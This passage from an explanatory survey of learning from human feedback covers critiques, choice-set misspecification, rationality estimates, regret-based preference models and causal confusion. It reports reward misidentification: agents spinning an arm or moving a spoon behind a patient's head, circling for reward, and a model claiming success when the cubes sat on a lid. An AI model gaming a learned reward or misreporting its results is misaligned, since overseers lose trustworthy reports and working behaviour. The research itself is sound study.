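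The advantage was much smaller after training and depended on how training used the rewrites. With the step-by-step evaluation and one randomly chosen rewrite per question, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose only from 42.7 to 43.3. Choosing better rewrites raised it to 44.0. Giving extra weight to words in the rewrites that the model would have been unlikely to write by itself raised it the most, to 47.1.

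In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model makes a second attempt after reading a critique of its first. It is then trained to make its first attempts more like the improved second ones.

Self-distillation doesn't need a second attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model acts as its own teacher. As *MulFeRL* (2026) describes the method, a copy of the model takes in the question, the original answer and the feedback, then calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of that answer. Training moves the original model's probabilities towards the copy's. If the feedback lowers the copy's probabilities for the words in one line of a calculation, the original model becomes less likely to write those words too. A comment on the whole answer thus works something like marks on individual words, without anyone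 having to place them.

This works only if the model can tell what the feedback implies for each word. Larger models gained more from self-distillation, and weaker models sometimes did worse with it than with GRPO.

### Where, why and what instead

Critique-GRPO's step-by-step evaluations could show where an answer went wrong, why, and how to fix it. The paper includes no test of a critique that gives only the location, so we can't tell how much of the 55 per cent came from each kind of information. Other experiments come closer to separating them.

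In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 planned routes through mazes with examples of correct steps in its prompt. Examples from places where earlier plans had failed helped much more than examples from random places, at least when the model had no picture of the maze, so the value of a correction depends partly on its location. Taking examples from the first error gave the best overall results, although using every error did slightly better on one measure.

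The replays by Canale and Soulis show that a good location isn't enough if the replacement is poor. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87 per cent of the failures, more often than any other model, but it ranked eighth at repairing them. In one run, nine models chose to replace the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and the agent failed in every continuation, though it had succeeded in three of five with its original refund.

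*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of knowing why an attempt failed from the effect of knowing what to do instead. In its tasks, a language model controls a simulated robot arm and faces a hidden obstacle. After a failed attempt, a fresh copy of the model received one of four kinds of feedback: that the attempt had failed, the measured error, the hidden cause, or the fix. Revealing the cause raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 43 to 93 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's from 29 to 71. Both models improved most of the way to the success rates they reached when told the fix, so they could usually work out what to do once they knew why they had failed. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a weaker model, succeeded only 61 per cent of the time when it knew the cause, partly because it handled objects less reliably.

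### When the model cannot supply the alternative

The location of a mistake is enough when the learner can produce the right alternative and recognise it. In the sorting puzzles, the model could produce the right step because the question contained everything it needed, but in one of the robot tasks a necessary fact was missing.

The robot had to put cubes into a box with a transparent lid. Claude Opus 5.5 lowered a cube, noticed that the arm had stopped early, decided it had reached the bottom, and let go. It then reported success, although the cubes were lying on top of the lid. From a mark on the moment of release, the model would have learned that something was wrong there, but not that there was a lid. It could have responded by pressing harder or letting go more gently. In about half of the attempts where Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra missed a hidden cause, the model blamed its movements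 and adjusted the speed, force or distance. Asking Opus 5.5 to check every part of the goal raised its success rate on such tasks from 0 to 13 per cent, while telling it the cause raised the rate to 88 per cent.

An agent can sometimes discover a missing fact by experimenting. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra up to three attempts at each task and, after a failure, told it only that it had failed. It succeeded on 86 per cent of the tasks when it could remember its earlier attempts, and on 62 per cent when it started afresh each time.

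Software agents also need more than the location of a mistake when the fix lies outside their own work. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compares the messages that tools return when an agent's request fails. When the agent had used the wrong unit or format, it recovered about equally well whether the message was generic, gave the cause or named the right next step. When the agent lacked permission, a message giving the cause was rarely enough, and most agents gave up. A request to re-authorize led to recovery in 28 per cent of trials, and naming the login tool raised this to 53 per cent.

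When a mistake depends on someone's private preference, the model can produce the right alternative but can't recognise it. Suppose someone asks a model to plan a birthday dinner and marks the dessert as wrong. The model can suggest hundreds of other desserts, almost certainly including one the person would like, but it has no test to confirm which one that is. Each further mark rules out only one dessert, so a short description such as "something with lemon" would save them both a lot of time.

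## What happens when the agent misreads the feedback?

A person who marks the dessert in a dinner plan may dislike it or just want it checked for nuts. A model that assumes dislike will replace a dessert that was fine. All feedback carries this risk, because an agent has to assume something about how the person chose the feedback to learn from it. The choice rule in the coffee example needs a list of the person's options, a number β for how reliably they pick the better ones, and a way to score each option. If the designer gets any of these wrong, the agent can confidently draw the wrong conclusion from honest feedback.

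### A mark that meant "notice this"

On its next trip, the coffee robot keeps well away from the child, and its owner taps the button to mean "remember how you did this". If the robot was designed to treat every tap as a complaint, it will pass closer next time. It would do better to estimate how this owner uses the button. If nine in ten of the owner's earlier taps were complaints, the robot can treat a new one as 9-to-1 evidence of disapproval. If only half were, a tap doesn't show whether the owner approves, and the robot should ask.

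A thumbs-up or thumbs-down avoids this confusion but can cause another, because people praise and punish relative to what they expected. An owner might give a new robot a thumbs-up when it spills half the coffee, then not react a month later when it spills a few drops. A robot that treats the thumbs-up as an absolute score will prefer the run that spilled half the coffee.

### Options the person never had

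Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that its owner wants it to keep away from the child or to pass close by, perhaps to check on them. Each extra metre of distance from the child adds 1 to the reward in the first case and subtracts 1 in the second. Suppose also that β is 1.

A robot brushes past a child, and its owner nudges it to pass a metre away. There was room for 2 or 3 metres, but the owner had a phone in one hand and pushed only as far as was easy. The robot learns to keep its distance if it treats the corrected route as merely better than its original one. But if it treats the corrected route as the best possible one, it will infer from the unused space that the owner likes it to pass close to the child.

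A demonstration can mislead the robot in the same way. The owner carries the cup past the child, 1 metre away, because a laundry rack blocks the rest of the room. The robot doesn't know about the rack. It also leaves brushing past the child off its list of options because it assumes nobody would consider it.

| Distances the robot thinks the owner chose from | What it concludes from "1 metre" |
|---|---|
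| 0 or 1 metre | Keep away, by 2.7 to 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres | Come close, by 2.7 to 1 |
| 1, 2 or 3 metres | Come close, by 7.4 to 1 |

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, fuller packet infers that the shopper likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

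They sorted these errors by whether the person could choose the best option across both lists, and by how the two lists overlap. They then simulated people giving demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava and a goal, using 24 random pairs of lists for each class of error. Regret here is how much less reward a robot gets than one that knows the person's real options, so it is negative when the wrong list happens to help.

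| Class | Who has the best option? | The robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Both | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only the robot's list | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only the robot's list | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.059 |

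Median regret was zero in every class, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. Swapping the person's list with the robot's turns A1 into A2, and whatever the robot loses in one case it gains in the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same feedback from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. The gains and losses cancel only on average, so a single error can still do harm.

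B3 is the dangerous class, with regret as high as 24.7 in one case. The option the person picked can be the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, a simulated person could choose only between two long routes through lava, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava. When the list also included the route the person had rejected, which made this a B2 error, the robot correctly learned that lava was bad but still inferred that the person liked long routes.

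Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a long list, since that makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In the laundry-rack example, adding the 0-metre route lowers the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1, but the robot still favours it. The peanut shopper had only one real option, so the robot can't learn anything about what they like from their choice, however long its list is.

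Most of the lists in these experiments were random, but in one test the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot's list also contained a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered and rejected that route, and this one error produced a regret of 0.666.

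### How reliable is each kind of feedback?

Even with the right list, the robot can overrate how carefully the person chose. In the earlier coffee example, a demonstrated route that avoids the rug but passes the child favours "the owner minds the rug" over "the owner minds the child" by e^(2β) to 1, which is 1.2 to 1 at β = 0.1, 7.4 to 1 at β = 1, and 403 to 1 at β = 3. Suppose the owner does mind the child but took a wrong turn while looking for a spoon. A robot that assumes β = 3 will be almost certain of the wrong answer, while one that assumes β = 0.1 will still be open to correction.

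Ghosal and colleagues show that this asymmetry is general. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward explains their feedback at least as well as any other reward does, whatever β the robot assumes. If the person does make a mistake, the probability of that feedback under the true reward, according to the robot's model, falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't measure β to choose a low value, although the robot will then take longer to settle on a reward.

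To measure β, a designer can give a person a known reward function, ask them to give feedback as if that reward function were their own, and find the β that best explains their answers. In simulation, four such reward functions with five pieces of feedback each were enough for a good estimate. The designer should repeat this for each kind of feedback, because the same weakness can affect one kind and not another. For example, a person who misjudges how a robot's controls respond will give poor demonstrations but can still tell which of two finished runs was better.

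Fitting β also helped when people's errors weren't random. One simulated person was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. After learning from this person's demonstrations, a robot that assumed β = 1 had a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than acting at random. Fitting β reduced the regret to 0.11, and a perfect model of the person's biases reduced it to 0.05. Fitting β didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because that bias changes what people do in ways that a single reliability number can't represent.

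In the study with seven people, fitting β significantly improved learning from the demonstrations (p = 0.02), which participants had to give at six steps per second. It made no significant difference for the comparisons (p = 0.34), which they answered almost perfectly. The researchers knew the true rewards because they had assigned them. Estimating β is harder at home with an owner who wants coffee, because the true rewards aren't known in advance.

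### Outcomes or decisions?

Most reward-learning systems assume that people comparing two clips prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also judge the quality of the decisions. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so the car loses no reward. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip therefore has the higher total reward, even though its car is about to crash.

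Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. When actions have predictable results, this is

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the total reward the agent could still earn from that point if it acted perfectly. The probability of preferring a clip then follows the same exponential rule as before, with lower regret in place of higher reward.

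In the locked-door example, the two models predict opposite preferences. In one clip, the agent takes the shed key from its hook. This has no immediate penalty, so the reward is 0, but the most the agent can still earn drops from 10 points to 9, a regret of 1. In another clip, the agent is already holding the shed key and goes back to swap it. It loses 1 point by doing so, but this is its best option, so the regret is 0. With β = 1, the total-reward model gives a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the clip with the mistake, while the regret model gives the same chance that they prefer the clip with the repair.

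To test which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid with a destination, coins, roadblocks and sheep, and the instructions gave the value of everything in dollars. The researchers scored each model's predictions on a scale where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.69. The total reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54 and 57 per cent. Regret describes people's choices better, but it still leaves much of what they chose unexplained.

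With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced a van that drove nearly as well as possible more often than the total-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always did. These results came after the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the total-reward model, which had done worse than driving at random without them.

A system that assumes people compare clips by total reward can also fail to learn what a task is meant to achieve. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step turns the loss into a gain, so the agent now does best by avoiding the goal for as long as it can. The addition raises the totals of any two clips of equal length by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal the change, even with unlimited data. The regret model can detect the change because adding the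 points alters which decisions are best.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why systems built on total reward can work even if people judge decisions. Such a system in effect learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and then uses that as its reward. Every good decision earns 0 and every bad one an immediate penalty, so an agent that maximises this reward still acts correctly, and learns quickly. But if the estimates are slightly off, the best action in some situations may earn a little more than 0. An agent that can return to those situations may then earn more reward by going round in circles than by finishing the task.

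The regret model can also be wrong, because it assumes that people recognise a good decision when they see one and ignore luck. On that assumption, they wouldn't prefer a clip of someone buying a lottery ticket just because the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the result or the choices, depending on their training and how the question is put. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that total reward is simpler to learn with and has more research behind it, so designers have practical reasons to keep using it. They could at least tell people whether to judge the result or the choices.

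### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In the most extensive comparison of feedback types so far, Metz and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by simulating the feedback instead of collecting it from people. They tested six kinds of feedback in ten tasks. In six tasks the agent made a simulated body run, hop or swim, in one it used a robot arm to sweep an object into place, and in three it drove on a highway. A program generated about 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback, most of them about clips of up to 50 steps. A neural network learned a reward function from each set, and a new agent trained on that reward.

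| Feedback | How the program produced it | What the reward function had to match |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted clips into ten bands by total reward | The rating from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Preferred the clip with more reward, skipping near-ties | The preference |
| Correction | Had expert agents replay the clip from its starting point, and kept the best replay if it beat the original | A preference for the replay over the original |
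| Demonstration | Used the same expert replays on their own | A preference for the replay over random behaviour |
| Description | Grouped similar situations and actions, and averaged their reward | The average for the group |
| Descriptive comparison | Compared two such groups | The preference |

When the feedback had no errors, the two descriptive kinds of feedback generally trained the best agents, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice, in every part of the test. In three tasks, some agents did as well as the experts. When the researchers reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons still worked relatively well.

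A learned reward function could be useful without resembling the true one. Those learned from corrections and demonstrations resembled it least, because they reflect what the experts did rather than the reward itself. Yet agents in the humanoid running task came close to expert performance with reward functions that correlated poorly with the true reward. In the task with a four-legged "ant", agents did badly even though the correlation was high.

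Metz and colleagues then added random noise to the rewards before producing the feedback. This changed some ratings and reversed some comparisons, mostly between clips of similar quality. For demonstrations, they altered the recorded situations and actions instead. As noise increased, reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, while those learned from descriptions were the most stable. The trained agents were often less affected than the reward functions, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, especially when the feedback was corrections. The researchers suggest that noise keeps the reward function from relying too heavily on tiny differences between clips.

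Combining all six kinds of feedback had mixed results. The simplest method averaged the six reward functions, and another gave more weight to whichever had the least uncertainty at each step. The combination matched the best single kind for the simulated cheetah, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In a smaller preliminary experiment, every pair of kinds that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone, so choosing which kinds to combine may work better than using them all.

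These results show how much a reward function can learn from each kind of feedback when the assumptions used to interpret it are correct, but not how well it would learn from people. The simulated judge compared clips by total reward, which exactly matched those assumptions, so nobody preferred the car that escaped the wall. Corrections came from the best of several experts, so nobody stopped at 1 metre because they were holding a phone. The errors were random and mostly small, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate slips and misunderstandings. They also simulated judges who compare decisions, but in the running tasks this gave nearly the same answers as total reward, so those tasks would be poorly suited to studying the difference.

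The strong result for descriptions needs particular caution, because a person would have to state the average reward for thousands of groups of joint angles and movements, which only a program can look up. The study also used the same number of pieces of each kind of feedback, although a demonstration may take far longer to give than a rating.

### What the choice of feedback reveals

Once a person has several ways to give feedback, their choice among them is also evidence. If an owner could have corrected the robot but only pointed at the problem, perhaps they didn't know what it should have done. Jeon and colleagues call this choice the meta-choice. They model it with the same exponential rule, applied one level up:

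P(kind i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ · average reward of the behaviour that kind i leads to).

Here β₀ measures how carefully the person picks the kind of feedback, separately from how well they then give it.

In a simulated test, a robot moved through a grid with lava and a goal, and a person could either push it onto another path or switch it off. In one layout, every available push led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice. A robot that took the unused pushes into account became more certain that lava was bad than one that considered only the off switch. In another layout, a push could avoid the lava. The person's decision to push when they could have switched the robot off showed that reaching the goal was worth something. In both layouts, the robot that considered the meta-choice, the person's choice between pushing and switching off, had lower regret in new grids, and its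 advantage grew with β₀.

The method can backfire if people give whatever kind of feedback is convenient. When the simulated person chose between the two kinds of feedback at random (β₀ = 0), a robot that assumed a deliberate choice formed badly distorted beliefs and had high regret. When the person chose with some care, getting the exact value of β₀ wrong made little difference to the robot's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should ignore the meta-choice if the person seems to make it poorly.

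Suppose the coffee robot thinks it equally likely that its owner does or doesn't know a remedy. An owner who doesn't know one can only point. If an owner who does know one would correct the robot 80 per cent of the time and otherwise point, pointing favours "no remedy known" by 5 to 1. If that owner would correct it only 20 per cent of the time, because the correction menu is three screens deep, the odds fall to 1.25 to 1. The robot therefore needs to know about the menu to interpret the pointing correctly.

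The student translators who could either mark or correct each sentence had two reasons to mark. The right word could be hard to find, and marking let them earn their fee faster. An agent that took every mark to mean "I don't know the right word" could easily have mistaken a wish to finish sooner for a gap in their German.

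## Which kinds of feedback keep an agent from learning the wrong goal?

An agent can read every piece of feedback correctly and still learn the wrong goal, because a rival goal may fit the same feedback just as well. Feedback protects against this only if the person would probably have given something different under the rival goal. In the choice model used for the coffee robot, the protection is a ratio:

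P(feedback | intended goal) / P(feedback | rival goal).

If the ratio is 1, the agent learns nothing about which goal is right, however often the person repeats the feedback. The further the ratio rises above 1, the fewer pieces of feedback the agent needs. In the rug-and-child figures, the ratio depended on the route the person picked as well as on the kind of feedback. If the child always sleeps on the rug, the ratio is 1 for every demonstration, comparison, correction and stop.

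The table shows what an agent can determine from one piece of each kind of feedback, assuming the person is honest and the agent interprets it correctly.

| Feedback | Which moment? | Which feature? | Good or bad? | What would be better? | Task or approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mark | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Signed mark | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Highlight on part of an image or text | Yes | If no rival feature shares that part | Only with a label | No | No |
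| Correction | Yes | If it changes only one feature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparison | No | If the runs differ in only one feature | Relative to the other run | Only the better of the two | No |
| Demonstration | No | If the person goes out of their way to avoid something | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparison with a stated reason | No | Yes | Relative to the other run | Only the better of the two | No |

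The last column shows whether the agent can distinguish doing the task from winning the person's approval. Most research on misgeneralization from feedback concerns the "which feature" column.

### Demonstrations and the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two cars that learn to drive by behavioural cloning. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so in the recordings it predicts braking almost perfectly. The first car learns to brake when the light is on. When the car drives itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The car with the masked dashboard drives well, even though it has less information.

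A car's failure to brake has the same cause as the agent's failure in CoinRun, which is that two explanations fit the training cases, although the car isn't competently pursuing a wrong goal. Demonstrations are especially prone to this because people usually continue an action for a while. Someone who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so any trace of the previous action predicts the next one.

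To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to what agents could see in five tasks. In the Atari game Pong, for example, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Agents that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations than agents that didn't, or failed completely. Testing them on unseen demonstrations didn't reveal the problem. In Pong, the agent that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better than the other agent did, but scored lower when it played.

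De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from a realistic driving simulator, where Dequan Wang and colleagues trained one car with a record of its past positions and one without. The car with the record predicted the demonstrations better but crashed nearly twice as often, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though both figures varied widely between runs.

Their remedy is to train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, so that each subset represents a guess about what the expert was responding to. The program then looks for situations where the guesses lead to different actions and asks the expert what to do there. The expert's answer is a correction, and it has a high ratio because the program chose a situation where the guesses disagree. DAgger, which also asks the expert but doesn't look for disagreements, needed hundreds of answers in Mountain Car and tens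 of thousands in Hopper to reach similar scores.

Asking the expert didn't work in the Atari games, where the program had to play whole games and compare the scores. The method also requires each input to correspond to one feature. When the researchers mixed the inputs in Mountain Car, the score after 20 expert answers fell from −140 to −165.

Later work mostly addresses particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with agents that repeat their previous action. Its method needs no further contact with the environment or the expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the situation in which a run starts and uses the results to mask misleading inputs. This method also needs no expert answers, but the researchers tested it only on two simple control tasks.

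*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that general-purpose robot policies still tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each known case has needed either its own fix or expensive queries to an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The paper also analyses a case in which copying an input solves the imitation problem exactly, so more demonstrations can't remove the shortcut.

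### Comparisons and the spinning arm

One reason to expect comparisons to be safer is that they include bad runs as well as good ones. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested them on three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching for a target, bringing a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and scratching a patient's itch. In each task, a program that knew the true reward compared 52,326 pairs of runs. A network learned a reward function from these comparisons, and an agent trained on that reward.

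| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the failing agent scored higher on the learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward did. The agents therefore failed because they were competently pursuing the wrong goal.

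A learned reward can be nearly perfect on the training runs and still be wrong, as it was for the feeding robot. In those runs, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the patient's face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling. The robot therefore got more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

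The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Speed was slightly correlated with success in the training runs, and the agent pushed it far beyond the speeds in those runs. This is a general weakness of learning a reward and then maximising it. The agent searches for the behaviour with the highest score and ends up with behaviour on which no comparison has tested the reward.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

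- **Distractor features.** Joint angles and speeds have no bearing on the true reward in the reaching task. Removing them from the network's input improved the agent's behaviour almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose misleading feature was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the network needed.
- **Noise.** When the simulated person made mistakes or skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, the agents did much worse, though the network still predicted new comparisons well. A reward function that was 99.5 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than one that was 98.5 per cent accurate and had less data.
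- **Partial observation.** If the network couldn't see the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the network could see everything. An agent with the same restricted view succeeded 99 per cent of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information harmed the learning of the goal and not the ability to do the task.

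These results show that a learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check, can be badly misleading, because the held-out comparisons come from the same kind of runs as the training ones and contain the same confounded features. Penalising the agent for leaving familiar territory didn't help. The agent exploited the penalty too, and performance got worse.

Chen and colleagues, who designed the task with the rippling water, tried choosing comparisons more carefully. Their method picks the run whose place in a ranking would most reduce the network's uncertainty. The person compares this run with others until its place is clear, and the program then works out how it compares with every run already ranked. A run that stops short of the goal with still water will rank low, which is evidence against still water being what matters.

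With the same number of questions, the average score in a task with lava rose from 8.70 with ordinary comparisons to 17.65. In the simplest task it rose from 12.90 to 18.13, but choosing isolated pairs by information gain lowered it to 7.33. The methods differed mainly in how many of the five training runs settled on the wrong goal. No method did well in a task about finding the right door. Five runs are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers warn that mistaken answers could disrupt the ranking.

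### Adding a reason

A person who compares two runs can also say why they chose one. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should fetch a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward function based only on colour fits this data perfectly, but it would score a small red box above a large blue one. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", the robot can learn to use size instead of colour.

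Their method, ReCouPLe, needs a way to connect the words to the runs. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which acts as a direction in space. A trainable encoder turns each run into a point φ in the same space. The program splits φ into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder:

φ_along = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_along.

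The reward of a run is φ · θ, where θ represents the task description, so the reward splits into the same two parts, one along the reason and a remainder. Training pushes the part along the reason to explain the person's choice by itself. It also pushes the remainder to be equal for the two runs, so that colour can't contribute to the choice through it. A looser version, which suits data in which people have many different reasons, only requires the difference along the reason to outweigh the difference in the remainder. A limit on the share of the reward that can lie along the reason keeps the remainder from disappearing.

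Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked two runs correctly, both for the stricter version of ReCouPLe and for a method that learned from the same comparisons without reasons.

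| Test | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube, two training tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Placing a cube, two training tasks | 82% | 94% |
| Picking up a cube, camera images, two training tasks | 17% | 71% |
| Picking up a cube, camera images, four training tasks | 53% | 96% |
| Pulling a cube, four training tasks | 91% | 86% |
| A new task, without any comparisons from it | 55% | 66% |

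A score of 17 per cent is much worse than guessing, because colour now indicates the wrong cube. The paper's headline gains are up to 1.5 times in reward accuracy under such shifts and 2 times in agents' performance on new tasks. The first matches the result for picking up a cube, where accuracy rose from 54 per cent with a reward learned from that task alone to 82 per cent.

How the program uses the reason matters a great deal. A simpler method, which trained the network to score runs on the stated reason as well as on the preference, reached only 62 per cent in the first test. Removing ReCouPLe's constraint on the remainder lowered average accuracy with swapped colours from 87 to 73 per cent.

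The projection doesn't rule out the wrong feature by itself. If the large cube were red in every task, the encoder could encode colour along the direction that means "larger" and satisfy every part of the training objective. It can't easily do so here, because the same reason accompanies a large red cube in one task and a large blue one in another. So ReCouPLe still needs some variation in the cases. The shared reason links them, which stops the network from learning "red" for one task and "blue" for the other.

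People don't have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy on picking up a cube was still 78 per cent. Replacing the single standard sentence with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy from 82 to 87 per cent. But a program made all the choices and wrote all the reasons, and in the cube tasks the stated reason was always the true one. People may give a reason that sounds sensible but isn't why they made the choice, and ReCouPLe would then tie the reward to the wrong feature more firmly than a comparison without a reason would.

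### Is a reason a mark or a correction?

The explanation "because the cube is larger" describes a feature of a run the person saw, without specifying what the robot should have done instead. An ordinary mark also describes an observed run without specifying an alternative, but it points to a moment rather than a feature. The explanation also needs to be attached to a comparison, as does the importance feedback in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues.

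Unlike a plain mark, a stated reason implies how the person would have judged a different run. Someone who prefers a run because the cube is larger implies that they wouldn't have preferred it for that reason if the cube had been small, and that a different colour wouldn't have changed their mind. A well-chosen correction can show the same thing by changing one feature and keeping the other, but then someone has to produce the second case.

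This gives reasons an unusual advantage in the house where the child always sleeps on the rug, because the owner can separate the two features just by saying "because of the child". But the robot must already have learned elsewhere which part of the scene "child" refers to.

Marks on regions of an image are weaker in this respect. In the study by Guan and colleagues, people outlined the parts of the picture that mattered. *GABRIL* (2025) gets similar information from where a person looks, and uses it to discourage an imitating agent from relying on irrelevant parts of the scene. A region can separate the child from the vase. It can also help in the *CIVIL* (2025) example, where a cup always stands next to a bowl and a robot learns to find the cup by looking at the bowl. But a region can't separate a cube's size from its colour, because the same pixels show both.

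### Highlighting words or editing them

The best evidence on whether pointing and correcting protect against misleading cues comes from programs that classify text. For example, a program learning to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones can use genre as a shortcut, because in one widely used collection "horror" appears more often in unfavourable reviews and "romantic" in favourable ones.

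In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to edit each review, changing only what was needed to reverse its verdict. An edited horror review is still a horror review, so the word "horror" now appears with both verdicts and no longer predicts either. Each original and its edit work like a run and its correction, even though the original isn't a mistake. The pair shows two nearly identical cases and the difference that separates good from bad.

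A simple linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80 per cent of new reviews right but only 51 per cent of edited ones. Doubling the number of original reviews raised its accuracy on edited reviews to 54 per cent. Adding the same number of edited reviews instead raised it to 87 per cent, and the classifier still got 84 per cent of unedited reviews right. BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, relied less on the shortcut. It got 86 per cent of edited reviews right when trained on the larger set of originals and 95 per cent when trained on the originals and edits together.

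*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) uses a small model to show why a program would use genre when the review also contains the reviewer's opinion. In the model, a verdict depends only on x₁, and x₂ is correlated with x₁ because both have a common cause. If x₁ is measured exactly, a regression gives x₂ no weight. If every coefficient and variance in the model is 1, adding measurement noise of variance 1 to x₁ lowers its weight from 1 to 0.6 and raises that of x₂ from 0 to 0.2. Likewise, a program that reads opinions imperfectly will rely partly on genre, which is easy to read.

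They then checked whether editing and highlighting pick out the same kind of words. In an older collection of reviews, people had highlighted the words that supported the verdict. The researchers replaced either the words people had chosen or the remaining words with random ones, trained classifiers on the result, and tested them on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. For the linear classifier, replacing the edited words lowered accuracy by 28.7 points, while replacing the rest raised it by 1.5. For another model, replacing the highlighted words lowered accuracy by 26.4 points, while replacing the rest raised it by 3.9. This pattern didn't appear when a program selected the words.

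So people appear to find the relevant words whether they edit a review or highlight it. But an edited review is another training example, while Kaushik and colleagues remark that it is less clear how a neural network should learn from highlights.

*Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) tests two ways of training a model with highlights. One trains the model to predict the highlights and the verdict together. The other trains it to extract the relevant words, then base the verdict on those words alone. The table gives BERT's scores without and with each kind of feedback, using the first method. The last row is for natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it.

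| Test | Highlights, in Katakkar and colleagues | Edits, in Kaushik and colleagues (2019) and Joshi and He |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 78.1 → 83.5 | 80.0 → 85.1 |
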